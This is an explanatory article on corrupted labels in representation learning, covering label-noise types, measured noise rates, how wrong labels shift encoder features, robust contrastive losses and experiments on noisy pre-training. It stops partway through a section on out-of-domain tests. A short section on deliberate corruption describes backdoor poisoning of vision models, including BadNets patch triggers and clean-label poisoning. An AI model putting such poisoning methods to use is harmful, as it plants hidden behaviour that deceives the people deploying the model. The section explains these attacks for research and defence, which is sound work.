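# Corrupted labels in representation learning: their effect on downstream classifiers and how they are detected

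## What counts as a corrupted label in representation learning?

Representation learning is the training of models to turn raw inputs, such as images or text, into vectors of numbers that other models can reuse. The part of the model that produces these vectors is called the encoder, and the numbers are called features. Developers usually train an encoder once, on a very large dataset, and then build many classifiers on top of it. Much of that training relies on labels, which may be class names typed by annotators or text that appeared beside an image on a web page. A corrupted label is one that does not fit its input. Researchers call accidental corruption label noise, and corruption meant to change how the trained model behaves label poisoning. Most research on corrupted labels uses images.

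### From pre-training to a downstream classifier

An annotator might label a blurry photograph of a truck "automobile". During pre-training, the first and largest round of training, the encoder turns the photograph into a feature vector, typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. A much smaller component, the projection head, uses this vector to predict the label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights of both the head and the encoder to bring the prediction closer to "automobile". After pre-training, as *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes, developers usually discard the head, which serves only the pre-training labels, and keep the encoder. They no longer use the photograph or its label either, but the error still affects the encoder's weights, which are used to process every later image.

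Suppose someone wants to sort satellite images by land use. They run their own labelled images through the encoder and train a new classifier, called the downstream classifier, on the features. The method that needs the least compute is a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains a single linear layer on its output. Researchers like to test feature quality this way because a linear layer can do little to repair poor features. A linear probe also works when the encoder's owner shares features but not weights.

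Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, continues training all the encoder's weights on the new task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a partial form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and adds small trainable modules to the encoder's layers. If a layer's weights form a 768-by-768 matrix $W$, LoRA can learn a correction $BA$, the product of a 768-by-8 and an 8-by-768 matrix, and the layer then uses $W + BA$. The correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W$. Chen and colleagues tried all three methods, and noise from pre-training affected the downstream tasks with each.

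They also tested the resulting classifiers on in-domain images, which come from the same distribution as the downstream training images, and on out-of-domain images, which come from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on photographs might have to recognise sketches.

### Class names, pairs and captions

The simplest form of label is a class name, which is wrong when it differs from the true class. In practice, researchers take the true class from a reference set they trust, but that reference can be disputed. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny pictures. Some CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. Workers tended to label these "man", which counts as an error because the official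 label is "flatfish", even though the picture does show a man.

Supervised contrastive learning also starts from class names, but it uses them to pair images rather than as targets for the encoder to predict. The loss in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) treats images in a training batch that share a label as positive pairs. It trains the encoder to give them similar features and to push other images away. A positive pair is wrong when its two images belong to different classes. Under label noise, the corrupted labels determine which pairs are positive, as *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) sets out. Our truck therefore forms a wrong pair with every real automobile in its batch. It forms a correct pair with a second truck also labeled "automobile", even though both class names are wrong. *Selective-Supervised Contrastive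 Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) treats such pairs as worth keeping.

Converting class labels into pairs of images that share a label increases the error rate. Suppose there are ten equally large classes and 20% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. Of all pairs with a shared label, 64% join two correctly labelled images, and fewer than 1% join two mislabelled images with the same true class. The remaining 36% or so wrongly join images from different true classes.

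Captions are the third form. Image-text contrastive learning, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP model, trains an encoder to match each image to its own text. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a collection of 5.8 billion such pairs, each made up of an image from a web page and the alt-text the site owner wrote for it. The collection has no fixed class labels, so the caption serves as the label. Captions can be wrong to different degrees. One may belong to a different picture, while another may mention the place and the photographer but leave out what the picture shows. *ReCon* (2025) cites an estimate that 3–20% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions, another web collection, are mismatched or only weakly matched. The range is probably wide partly because there is no clear line between a poor caption and a wrong one. Experimenters tend to avoid this difficulty. Chen and colleagues, for example, made wrong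 captions by swapping the texts of randomly chosen pairs, which produces clear mismatches but few of the half-relevant captions common on the web.

### Symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise

The noise rate is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in which classes the annotators confuse, and a transition matrix records these confusions. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the observed label $j$. The values below are invented for illustration.

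| Noise type | True class | Observed "automobile" | Observed "truck" | Observed "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | automobile | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Symmetric | truck | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Symmetric | bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Asymmetric | automobile | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | truck | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | bird | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the classes are equally large, both matrices have a noise rate of 20%. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly, so with $K$ classes and noise rate $\epsilon$, the diagonal entries are $1-\epsilon$ and all others are $\epsilon/(K-1)$. Asymmetric noise concentrates the errors on particular classes, usually similar ones. The human labels that Wei and colleagues collected look like a mixture of the two. Annotators swap trucks and automobiles about 25–30% of the time, mislabeled animals mostly get the label of another animal, and a small number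 of errors are spread across the remaining class pairs.

Under both kinds, all trucks are equally likely to get the wrong label. Under instance-dependent noise, a blurry truck may be much more likely than a sharp one to be labeled "automobile", so no single matrix describes the dataset. To check whether human errors behave this way, Wei and colleagues split the images of each true class into five clusters of similar features and estimated the transition probabilities in each cluster. They then did the same with synthetic labels generated from the same average matrix. The human probabilities varied between clusters, while the synthetic ones hardly did, and a t-test rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of noise were the same (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). The test reused the same images ten times with small alterations, so the exact p-value deserves little weight, but the variation between clusters is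 also clear from the estimates.

The difference between human and synthetic label noise matters because most experiments use synthetic noise, which is easier to produce. A network trained in the ordinary way on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10 reached 77.7% test accuracy, 9 points lower than the same network trained on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points. Both results are for classifiers tested on the task they were trained for, so they don't show whether human errors also do more damage to features reused for other tasks.

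### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

Measuring a noise rate requires a second, better set of labels, which few large datasets have. CIFAR-10N, the relabelled version of CIFAR-10, has one. Wei and colleagues collected three labels for each of its 50,000 training images and assembled several label sets from them. For Food-101N, Lee, He and colleagues (*CleanNet*, 2017) gathered 310,000 web images of 101 dishes, had people check some of the labels, and estimated that about 80% were correct. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary manuscript, reports that 18.4% of the 52,867 checked training images it used had wrong labels.

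| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1 | one worker per image | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine classes | one worker per image | 40.2% |
| Food-101N | web search | 18.4% |
| Clothing1M | online shops | about 38% |

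The 40.2% error rate for CIFAR-10N overstates how often people err, because Wei and colleagues deliberately selected workers' wrong answers as a stress test. A single worker was wrong about 17–18% of the time, and voting halved that. Voting cannot remove errors that all three workers share. They agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all correct on only 59.79%, which leaves roughly 240 images on which they independently gave the same wrong label.

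The Food-101N checkers marked whether a web label was right but did not supply the true dish when it was wrong, so their checks give a noise rate but no transition matrix. In Clothing1M, a set of a million fashion images, some images have both a web label and a correct one, so researchers can estimate which garments get confused.

### Wrong labels before and after the hand-over

A wrong label is harder to find and remove in pre-training data than in downstream data. The person building the classifier has the downstream dataset, so they can inspect its labels and remove the bad ones. But they often have only the encoder from pre-training and cannot retrain it, and the pre-training data may be secret or too large to check.

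Chen and colleagues note that nearly all research on noisy labels studies noise in the downstream labels, and they propose the name "noisy model learning" for the case where the noise is in the pre-training data. The two are easy to confuse because the same datasets are used to study both. Li and colleagues start from encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tune them on CIFAR-10N, so the wrong labels they look for are downstream. If they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10N and reused the encoder for another task, the same labels would have been pre-training noise. A method that handles noisy downstream labels well may be no use to someone who receives an encoder already pre-trained on noisy labels.

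### Deliberate corruption

An attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and what labels to give them, so a few corrupted examples can have an effect that thousands of accidental errors would not. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, BadNets. In this attack, the attacker adds a small visible patch to a few training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary images but assigns nearly every image with the patch to the target class. This learned behaviour is called a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger.

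*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker alters. Label attacks change only the labels, which is enough even to plant a backdoor. Input attacks, usually called clean-label poisoning, alter the images but keep the labels plausible, so a reviewer comparing an image with its label finds nothing wrong. Most backdoor attacks, including BadNets, change both. A clean-label attack corrupts no labels, but it is relevant here because a defence that checks only labels will miss it.

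Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, which the victim can notice. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs, and a backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that carries the trigger. In both cases, the attacker wants the model to handle other inputs normally. Papers on backdoors therefore report both clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary test images, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. If the test set has ten equally large classes and includes images that already belong to the attacker's class, even a good model with no backdoor has an attack success rate of about 10%.

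The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. It is the counterpart of the noise rate, but a much weaker predictor of the damage.

### Scoring a label audit

A label audit scores every training label by how likely it is to be wrong, and a reviewer checks the labels in order, starting with the most suspect. Suppose two audits rank the same ten labels, two of which are wrong.

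| Audit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th–10th | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | all right | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | all right | 0.81 | 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and eight right labels make 16 such comparisons. Each audit orders 13 of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, whatever the noise rate.

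AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more on the top of the list. A common way to compute it is to find, at each wrong label, the share of labels up to and including it that are wrong, and then average these shares. Audit A's shares are 1/1 and 2/5, which average 0.70, and audit B's are 1/2 and 2/4, which average 0.50. A random ranking scores roughly the noise rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is impressive when 1% of the labels are wrong and poor when 40% are.

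When errors are rare, an audit with a high AUROC can still flag mostly correct labels. If 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, an audit that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones gives the reviewer 450 wrong labels and 2,475 right ones, so about six out of every seven flags are false alarms.

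## How does a wrong label change the features an encoder learns?

Training on a wrong label moves an image's features towards those of the wrong class. All images share the same encoder weights, so this also shifts the features of similar images. The size of the shift depends on the training objective, whether the label errors follow a pattern, and how long training continues.

### From the classifier head back to the encoder

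When the labels are class names, developers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. The classifier head, which predicts the label from an image's feature vector $h$, has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and gives that class the score $w_k \cdot h$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to one. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label, and its gradient with respect to the features is

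$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y .$$

Training moves $h$ against this gradient, towards the weight vector of the labelled class and away from the average of all the class vectors, where each vector is weighted by its class's current predicted probability. The features of a truck image labelled "automobile" therefore move towards the automobile vector.

Training can only move $h$ by changing the encoder's weights. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) traces the error back through the network by multiplying it by the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each weight affects each output. If a truck is labeled correctly, the error for the truck class is $p_{\text{truck}} - 1$, which is negative, so the update raises the truck score. If it is mislabeled, the error is $p_{\text{truck}}$, which is positive, so the update for the true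 class reverses direction and lowers the score.

Across many trucks, most of these reversals cancel out. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the average target for a truck is 0.8 on "truck" and 0.022 on each of the other nine classes. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. With clean labels, its error is −0.9 on the true class and +0.1 on each other class. With the noisy labels, the average errors are −0.7 and +0.078. Every entry has shrunk by the same factor,

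$$1 - \frac{K\epsilon}{K-1} = 0.78,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon$ the noise rate. The average update still points in the right direction but is 22% weaker. With ten classes, the factor reaches zero only at a noise rate of 90%, where the labels carry no information.

Asymmetric errors don't cancel in this way. Suppose trucks and automobiles swap labels 30% of the time and every other label is right, which makes the overall noise rate only 6%. The average target for a truck is now 0.7 "truck" and 0.3 "automobile". A network that predicts these averages needs a truck score only 0.85 above its automobile score, since $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. For automobiles the difference is −0.85, so the two classes are 1.7 apart on this scale, compared with 7.2 under 20% symmetric noise. The head can account for part of this reduction by making its truck and automobile vectors more alike,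 so the distance between the features need not shrink by the full ratio. But the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the two classes far apart, and a later task may depend on that distinction.

### False pairs in supervised contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning has no class vectors, so images are pulled towards each other instead. A projection head maps each image's features to a shorter vector, and the loss compares these vectors. Let $z_i$ be the vector for image $i$, $P(i)$ the other images in the batch with the same label, and $A(i)$ all the other images in the batch. The loss for image $i$ is

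$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)} ,$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives two parts: a push away from the whole batch, weighted by similarity, and a pull towards the plain average of the positives. The labels affect only the pull, because the sum in the denominator runs over every other image whatever its label.

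How far wrong labels distort that average depends on the share of same-label pairs that truly share a class. With balanced classes and symmetric noise, an image labelled "automobile" is a real automobile with probability $1-\epsilon$ and belongs to any particular other class with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. Two such images are both automobiles with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$. They can also share one of the $K-1$ other classes, each with probability $(\epsilon/(K-1))^2$. The total is

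$$(1-\epsilon)^2 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{K-1},$$

which gives the 64% mentioned earlier for ten classes and 20% noise. At low noise rates the false share is roughly $2\epsilon$, because either label can spoil the pair.

False pairs affect mislabelled images more than correctly labelled ones. For an automobile with the right label, 80% of the positives are automobiles and the rest are spread thinly over nine classes, so the average still points towards automobiles. The mislabelled truck has the same mix of positives, with only about 2% trucks, so its average also points towards automobiles.

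### Swapped captions

In image-text contrastive learning, each image's own caption is its only positive, and the other captions in the batch are its negatives. The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its caption. A second term applies the same loss to each caption, with the images in the batch as candidates.

In an invented batch of four image-caption pairs, a photograph of a truck has a similarity of 0.3 to a truck caption and 0.1 to any other, with $\tau = 0.07$. If the photograph is paired with its own caption, its loss is 0.16. If it is paired with a caption about a beach and the batch contains no truck caption, all four captions have a similarity of 0.1 and the loss is 1.4. If the truck caption is in the batch but attached to another image, the loss rises to 3.0, because training now pushes the model to rank the right caption below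 the wrong one. This last case is rare in large web collections, since the displaced caption will usually be in another batch. Captions of other trucks are more common, and the loss pushes the photograph away from those too.

Swapping captions at random creates fewer false pairs than flipping class labels at the same rate. If 20% of captions are swapped, 20% of the positive pairs are wrong, compared with 36% in the class-label example, because each pair contains only one caption that can be wrong. The random errors also tend to average out over many images. A website that puts the same misleading text beside every truck image would create a consistent error, which is more like asymmetric noise.

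### Shared patterns first, single errors later

Early in training, the correctly labelled trucks push the weights in similar directions, while the mislabelled ones push them towards nine different classes. The network therefore learns what trucks have in common before it learns the wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on partly shuffled labels first get better at predicting the true labels, then get worse as they fit the training labels more closely (recounted in Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*).

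The reversal follows from the same gradient. Suppose the network has learned the average target and predicts "truck" with probability 0.8 for every truck. The error vector then has length 0.21 for a correctly labelled truck and 1.26, six times as long, for a mislabelled one. These errors cancel only while the network treats all trucks alike. A large network can lower the loss further by memorising the mislabelled photographs, using details peculiar to each one. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* analyses this process in a linear model, where the classes differ along one direction. If the inputs have enough dimensions, the model can use the directions at right angles to it to fit every wrong label.

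Stopping training early should therefore limit the damage from scattered errors, but it helps less against systematic ones. If annotators regularly label blurry trucks "automobile", that error is a shared pattern, which the network can learn early.

### Which layers absorb the wrong labels

Researchers disagree about where in the network memorisation happens. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which a network was trained on random labels and each layer was then tested with a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the correct labels. Accuracy fell sharply in the deep layers. Stephenson and colleagues (2021) likewise found, using a geometric analysis, that memorisation happens mainly in the deeper layers and hardly affects the earlier ones.

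*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested the network's weights instead, by rewinding or retraining individual layers. It found that the final layers were not critical for reproducing the wrong labels. The survey summarises the result as memorisation in a small set of neurons spread over several layers. For text, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) applied four localisation techniques to four language models trained on data with some wrong labels. Many layers contributed to memorisation, but the late ones mattered less than the early ones in the 12-layer models and less than the middle ones in a 24-layer model.

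These results conflict less than they seem to, because the features at any layer depend on all the weights before it. A small change in an early layer may be hard to detect there but obvious ten layers later, so tests of features can show damage in deep layers even when earlier weights cause much of it. Tests of features are more informative for downstream users because they receive the features at the encoder's output.

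Ketha and Ramaswamy found that features learned from corrupted labels can keep more information about the true classes than the network's predictions reflect. They trained small networks on image sets with 20% to 100% of the labels shuffled, until the networks fitted nearly all the training labels or reached 500 epochs. They then grouped each layer's outputs for the training images by corrupted label, fitted a subspace to each group, and assigned each test image to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with its features. With one exception, this classifier beat the network's test accuracy on at least one layer. For a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the relative gain in accuracy was up to 119%. When they rebuilt the subspaces from the true labels, the gain reached 229%.

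The percentages are less impressive than they look. A relative gain of 119% is possible only if the network itself was less than 46% accurate, and most of the networks had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting. Downstream users may also not receive the features from the best layer. Still, part of the error clearly comes from the head, which turns features into predictions and which developers discard before they reuse the encoder.

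### What an encoder learns from random labels

An encoder trained on entirely random labels can learn nothing about the classes from them, but it still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 different images. In one configuration, the network learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. The speed-up remained after they rescaled the pre-trained weights to their original size, so larger weights don't explain it.

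Maennel and colleagues trace the benefit partly to the first layer. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs and random labels, the weights there come to vary along the same principal directions as the data. These directions don't depend on the labels, the architecture or the learning rate. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the first layer aligned in nearly the same way with real labels as with random ones. They attribute this to the fact that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels carries almost no information about the class, so a wrong label changes little in this layer. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites several other studies, from 2014 to 2023, in which networks trained on noisy labels still learned useful features, especially in early layers.

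The later layers can cancel out the benefit of pre-training on random labels. With a different initial weight scale and a different number of random classes, pre-training slowed learning on the second task. The later layers had specialised in the first set of images, and many of their neurons gave zero output on the new ones, so they passed on no gradient. In both configurations, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower than without pre-training, so faster learning does not prove that the features are better.

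Maennel and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the small random crops and colour changes that are standard in practice, because augmentation provides a weak training signal. If several altered copies of a photograph share a random label, training encourages the encoder to give them similar features. Exemplar-CNN, an earlier method that they discuss, is the extreme case, in which every image has its own class. Random labels may therefore do less harm in ordinary training than in their experiments.

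### Selecting pairs, and why human errors get through

If false pairs distort the features, an obvious remedy is to train only on pairs that look right. Sel-CL, the method in *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, does this at every epoch:

1. It begins with a short round of contrastive training without labels, which gives rough features.
2. It finds the 250 nearest neighbours of each image and takes their most common label as a pseudo-label. It then compares each image's given label with the pseudo-labels around it.
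3. It keeps the images whose given labels agree best with their neighbourhoods, balanced across classes, and pairs those that share a label.
4. It adds other same-label pairs if they are similar enough, with a threshold taken from the similarities among the pairs it already trusts.
5. It trains on these pairs and repeats the selection with the improved features. Images in no trusted pair still take part, but without their labels.

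The fourth step can recover two trucks that are both labelled "automobile". The method does not require the noise rate, but it does make assumptions about the noise. On CIFAR-100, its settings for how many examples and pairs to treat as reliable differ between symmetric and asymmetric noise.

Trusting the pairs with the most similar features works only if false pairs, which share a label only because of an error, have dissimilar features. Long, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Understanding and Mitigating Human-Labelling Errors in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, using encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the false pairs were clearly less similar than the true ones. But when the errors were human, the similarities of false and true pairs overlapped heavily. People tend to mislabel an image when it resembles the wrong class,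 and this resemblance also leads the encoder to give it features similar to those of that class. Long and colleagues call these false pairs "easy positives". A method that trusts the most similar pairs will accept many of them and may discard true pairs that look different, such as a truck seen from the front and one seen from the side.

The 99% figure often quoted with this finding is easy to misread, and two versions of the study describe it differently. The first version of *Elucidating and Overcoming the Challenges of Label Noise in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Long, Killick and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the share of labelling errors that appear as easy positives. The later version gives 99.04% for CIFAR-100 as the share of wrong training signals that come from false positive pairs rather than false negative pairs, which have the same true class but different labels. This share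 does not measure how similar the pairs are. The first version estimates that 11.4% of positive pairs and 0.11% of negative pairs are wrong, and these estimates have the same ratio.

The figure also compares the rates of false positives and false negatives, not their numbers. Negative pairs are far more common than positive pairs, so with balanced classes and symmetric noise there are about as many false negatives as false positives. Long and colleagues are still right to concentrate on false positives because, in the loss above, a false positive adds an image of the wrong class to the average of the positives, while a false negative only removes one image from it.

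Their own loss gives less weight to positives that are already close, the opposite of what Sel-CL does, and they report higher accuracy than earlier methods on ten datasets. The gain may not come from suppressing human errors, because they also expect distant true pairs to improve the features, which could raise accuracy even if every label were right. The preprint *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) forms pairs from the model's own predictions instead of the given labels, and weights those predictions by their estimated reliability. Estimating reliability requires a small set of clean labels.

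### Losses designed to tolerate wrong labels

Another approach keeps all the pairs and changes the loss. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* proves that, with balanced classes and symmetric noise, the expected loss on noisy labels is

$$\tilde{R} = (1-\lambda)^2 R + \lambda(2-\lambda)\,\Delta R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{K\epsilon}{K-1}.$$

$R$ is the expected loss on clean labels, and $\Delta R$ is the loss when the positives are images drawn at random. The factor $1-\lambda$ is the 0.78 from the cross-entropy example, squared because each pair depends on two labels. With ten classes and 20% noise, the clean loss has a weight of 0.60 and the loss on random pairs has a weight of 0.40.

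If $\Delta R$ is the same for every encoder, noisy and clean labels lead to the same best encoder. The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, does not meet this condition. In the limit of very many pairs, its $\Delta R$ is smallest when all images have the same features, so label noise pushes the encoder towards features that do not distinguish between images. Mao and colleagues write that noisy labels directly cause "feature collapse", but the formula implies only a push in that direction, which the clean loss opposes.

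The framework's remedy, SymNCE, adds a second loss whose random-pair term cancels the one in the first loss, leaving only a constant. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise. The contrastive results come from linear probes. RINCE is an earlier loss designed for noisy pairs.

| Training loss | 0% noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 41.4 |
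| Supervised contrastive | 93.1 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 55.6 |
| RINCE | 86.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| SymNCE | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 60.7 |

SymNCE does best up to 60% noise, but at 80% RINCE is almost 20 points ahead. The theorem covers RINCE only for one value of its weighting parameter, about 0.09 in these experiments, and the comparison used 0.01. The theorem's condition is therefore evidently sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The probes were also trained on noisy labels, so the results in the table reflect damage to both the features and the probe. They don't measure how good the features would be for a new, cleanly labelled task.

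The assumptions leave out much of the noise in real datasets. The proof for asymmetric noise requires every pair of classes to be confused to the same degree. If only cats and dogs swap labels, they overlap with each other but not with ships, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that errors do not depend on the image, but in the human labels of CIFAR-10 they do. SymNCE may still help. On Clothing1M, whose errors come from online shops, it reached 65.2%, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary supervised contrastive loss.

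## How much accidental label noise reaches downstream tasks?

An encoder can be trained with a fair amount of accidental label noise before the classifiers built on it get noticeably worse, provided that the classifiers are tested on images similar to those they were trained on. On other kinds of image, accuracy starts to fall with the first few per cent of wrong labels. Most of the evidence comes from one group's experiments with randomly placed errors.

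### Four sets of encoders at five noise rates

To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues pre-trained the same models repeatedly with different amounts of label noise, then tested each encoder on the same set of new tasks, which had their own labels. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads an image as a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covered only ResNet-50, but its appendices contain most of the exact downstream figures.

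To corrupt class names, they took ImageNet-1K (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) and changed 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels to another class at random. To corrupt captions, they swapped the texts of randomly chosen pairs among the 15 million image-text pairs of YFCC15M, at the same rates. The training data for the caption-trained ViT-B/16 also included CC12M, for a total of about 27 million pairs. Both kinds of data already contained errors, so these rates measure only the added noise, and even the encoders at 0% were trained on some wrong labels or captions.

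The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1K's validation images straight after pre-training. For the caption-trained models, this is zero-shot accuracy. The model compares each image with a short text for each class and picks the best match, without training on ImageNet labels.

| Added noise | ResNet-50, class names | ViT-B/16, class names | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B/16, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
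| 0% | 79.96 | 78.70 | 32.64 | 45.43 |
| 5% | 79.18 | 78.13 | 30.86 | 44.10 |
| 10% | 78.61 | 77.19 | 29.54 | 43.22 |
| 20% | 76.27 | 74.67 | 27.72 | 40.48 |
| 30% | 73.11 | 68.12 | 26.53 | 38.57 |

With class names, ResNet-50 loses less than 7 points when almost a third of its labels are wrong. But random flips among 1,000 classes are a mild form of noise. At 30% noise, 70% of the images in a class still carry the right label, and each wrong class name appears on only about 0.03% of them. The right label outnumbers any single wrong one by more than 2,000 to 1, so the errors largely cancel. The training recipe also discouraged the networks from fitting individual labels. For ResNet-50 it included label smoothing, which moves a little of the target from the labelled class to all the others, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Networks trained without such techniques might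 have lost more points.

Swapped captions do more of their damage at low rates than wrong class names do. Swapping 5% of captions lowered the caption-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 5% (1.78 points out of 32.64), while making 5% of class names wrong lowered the other ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1%. Some of the loss in every column may come from having fewer correct labels rather than from the wrong ones. An encoder pre-trained on only the correctly labelled 70% of ImageNet would help separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues compare their noisy encoders only with one trained on the full original dataset.

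They conclude from these figures that ViT-B/16 is less robust to noise than ResNet-50. With class names, nearly all the difference appears at 30% noise, where ViT-B/16 loses 10.6 points and ResNet-50 loses 6.9. With captions, ViT-B/16 loses slightly more points but a smaller share of its accuracy, 15% compared with 19%. The two models also had different training recipes and, for captions, different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

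### Small gains when test and training images match

The in-domain tests cover 14 image datasets, whose subjects include pets, cars, aircraft, textures, house numbers, satellite scenes and tissue samples. The satellite dataset, EuroSAT, counts as in-domain because the classifier is both trained and tested on satellite images, even though they look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% to 100% of each dataset's training images, with three random seeds.

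Average accuracy peaked at 5% or 10% noise and then declined, with both architectures and with both class names and captions. The encoders pre-trained with 5% or 10% noise also usually did better than the clean one on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to half the downstream training labels flipped.

The gain from 5% label noise looks very small. Chen and colleagues report averages over 14 datasets for a small two-layer classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-50 encoder. With encoders trained on class names, the averages are 73.96% at 0% noise, 73.97% at 5% and 73.13% at 10%. With caption-trained encoders, they are 66.11, 66.19 and 65.93%. The gains at 5% noise are therefore 0.01 and 0.08 points, and at 10% both averages are below the clean ones. In other versions of the same classifier, trained with various penalties on its features, the 5% encoder ranges from 1.3 points ahead of the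 clean one to 0.4 behind.

Gains of a few hundredths of a point are too small to separate from chance. The same appendix gives the spread across three seeds for linear probes on another encoder, EfficientNet-B3. If the seeds vary independently on each dataset, that spread implies a standard error of about 0.16 points for the difference between two 14-dataset averages. The appendix also seems to contain a copying error, because it lists PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images, with the ten classes and exact size of SVHN, a set of house numbers. For several encoders, the accuracies on the two datasets also match to two decimal places. If the averages count one dataset twice, such small differences between them are even less reliable.

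Pre-training is a larger source of uncertainty. The three seeds repeat only the downstream training, and Chen and colleagues give a single pre-training accuracy for each noise rate, without a spread, which suggests that they trained one encoder per rate. Two encoders trained on identical data differ a little because they start from different random weights and are trained on the images in a different order. The earlier version reports that the 5% or 10% encoder beat the clean one on every dataset, but all 14 results share the same encoders, and one lucky pre-training run can raise accuracy on many datasets at once.

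The separately trained sets of encoders provide better evidence. If the encoders trained with 0, 5 and 10% noise were equally good, one of the two noisy ones would score best two-thirds of the time, and this would happen in all four sets by chance about one time in five. The experiments therefore support the claim that 5% random noise does little or no harm in-domain, but repeated pre-training runs are needed to show whether it helps.

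### Losses on other kinds of image

For the out-of-domain tests, Chen and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art of 345 classes of object. They trained a linear probe on the photographs or the sketches and tested it on the other styles. They also trained probes for the caption-based encoders on ImageNet-1K and tested them on six variants of it, including one made up of sketches and another, ObjectNet, that shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

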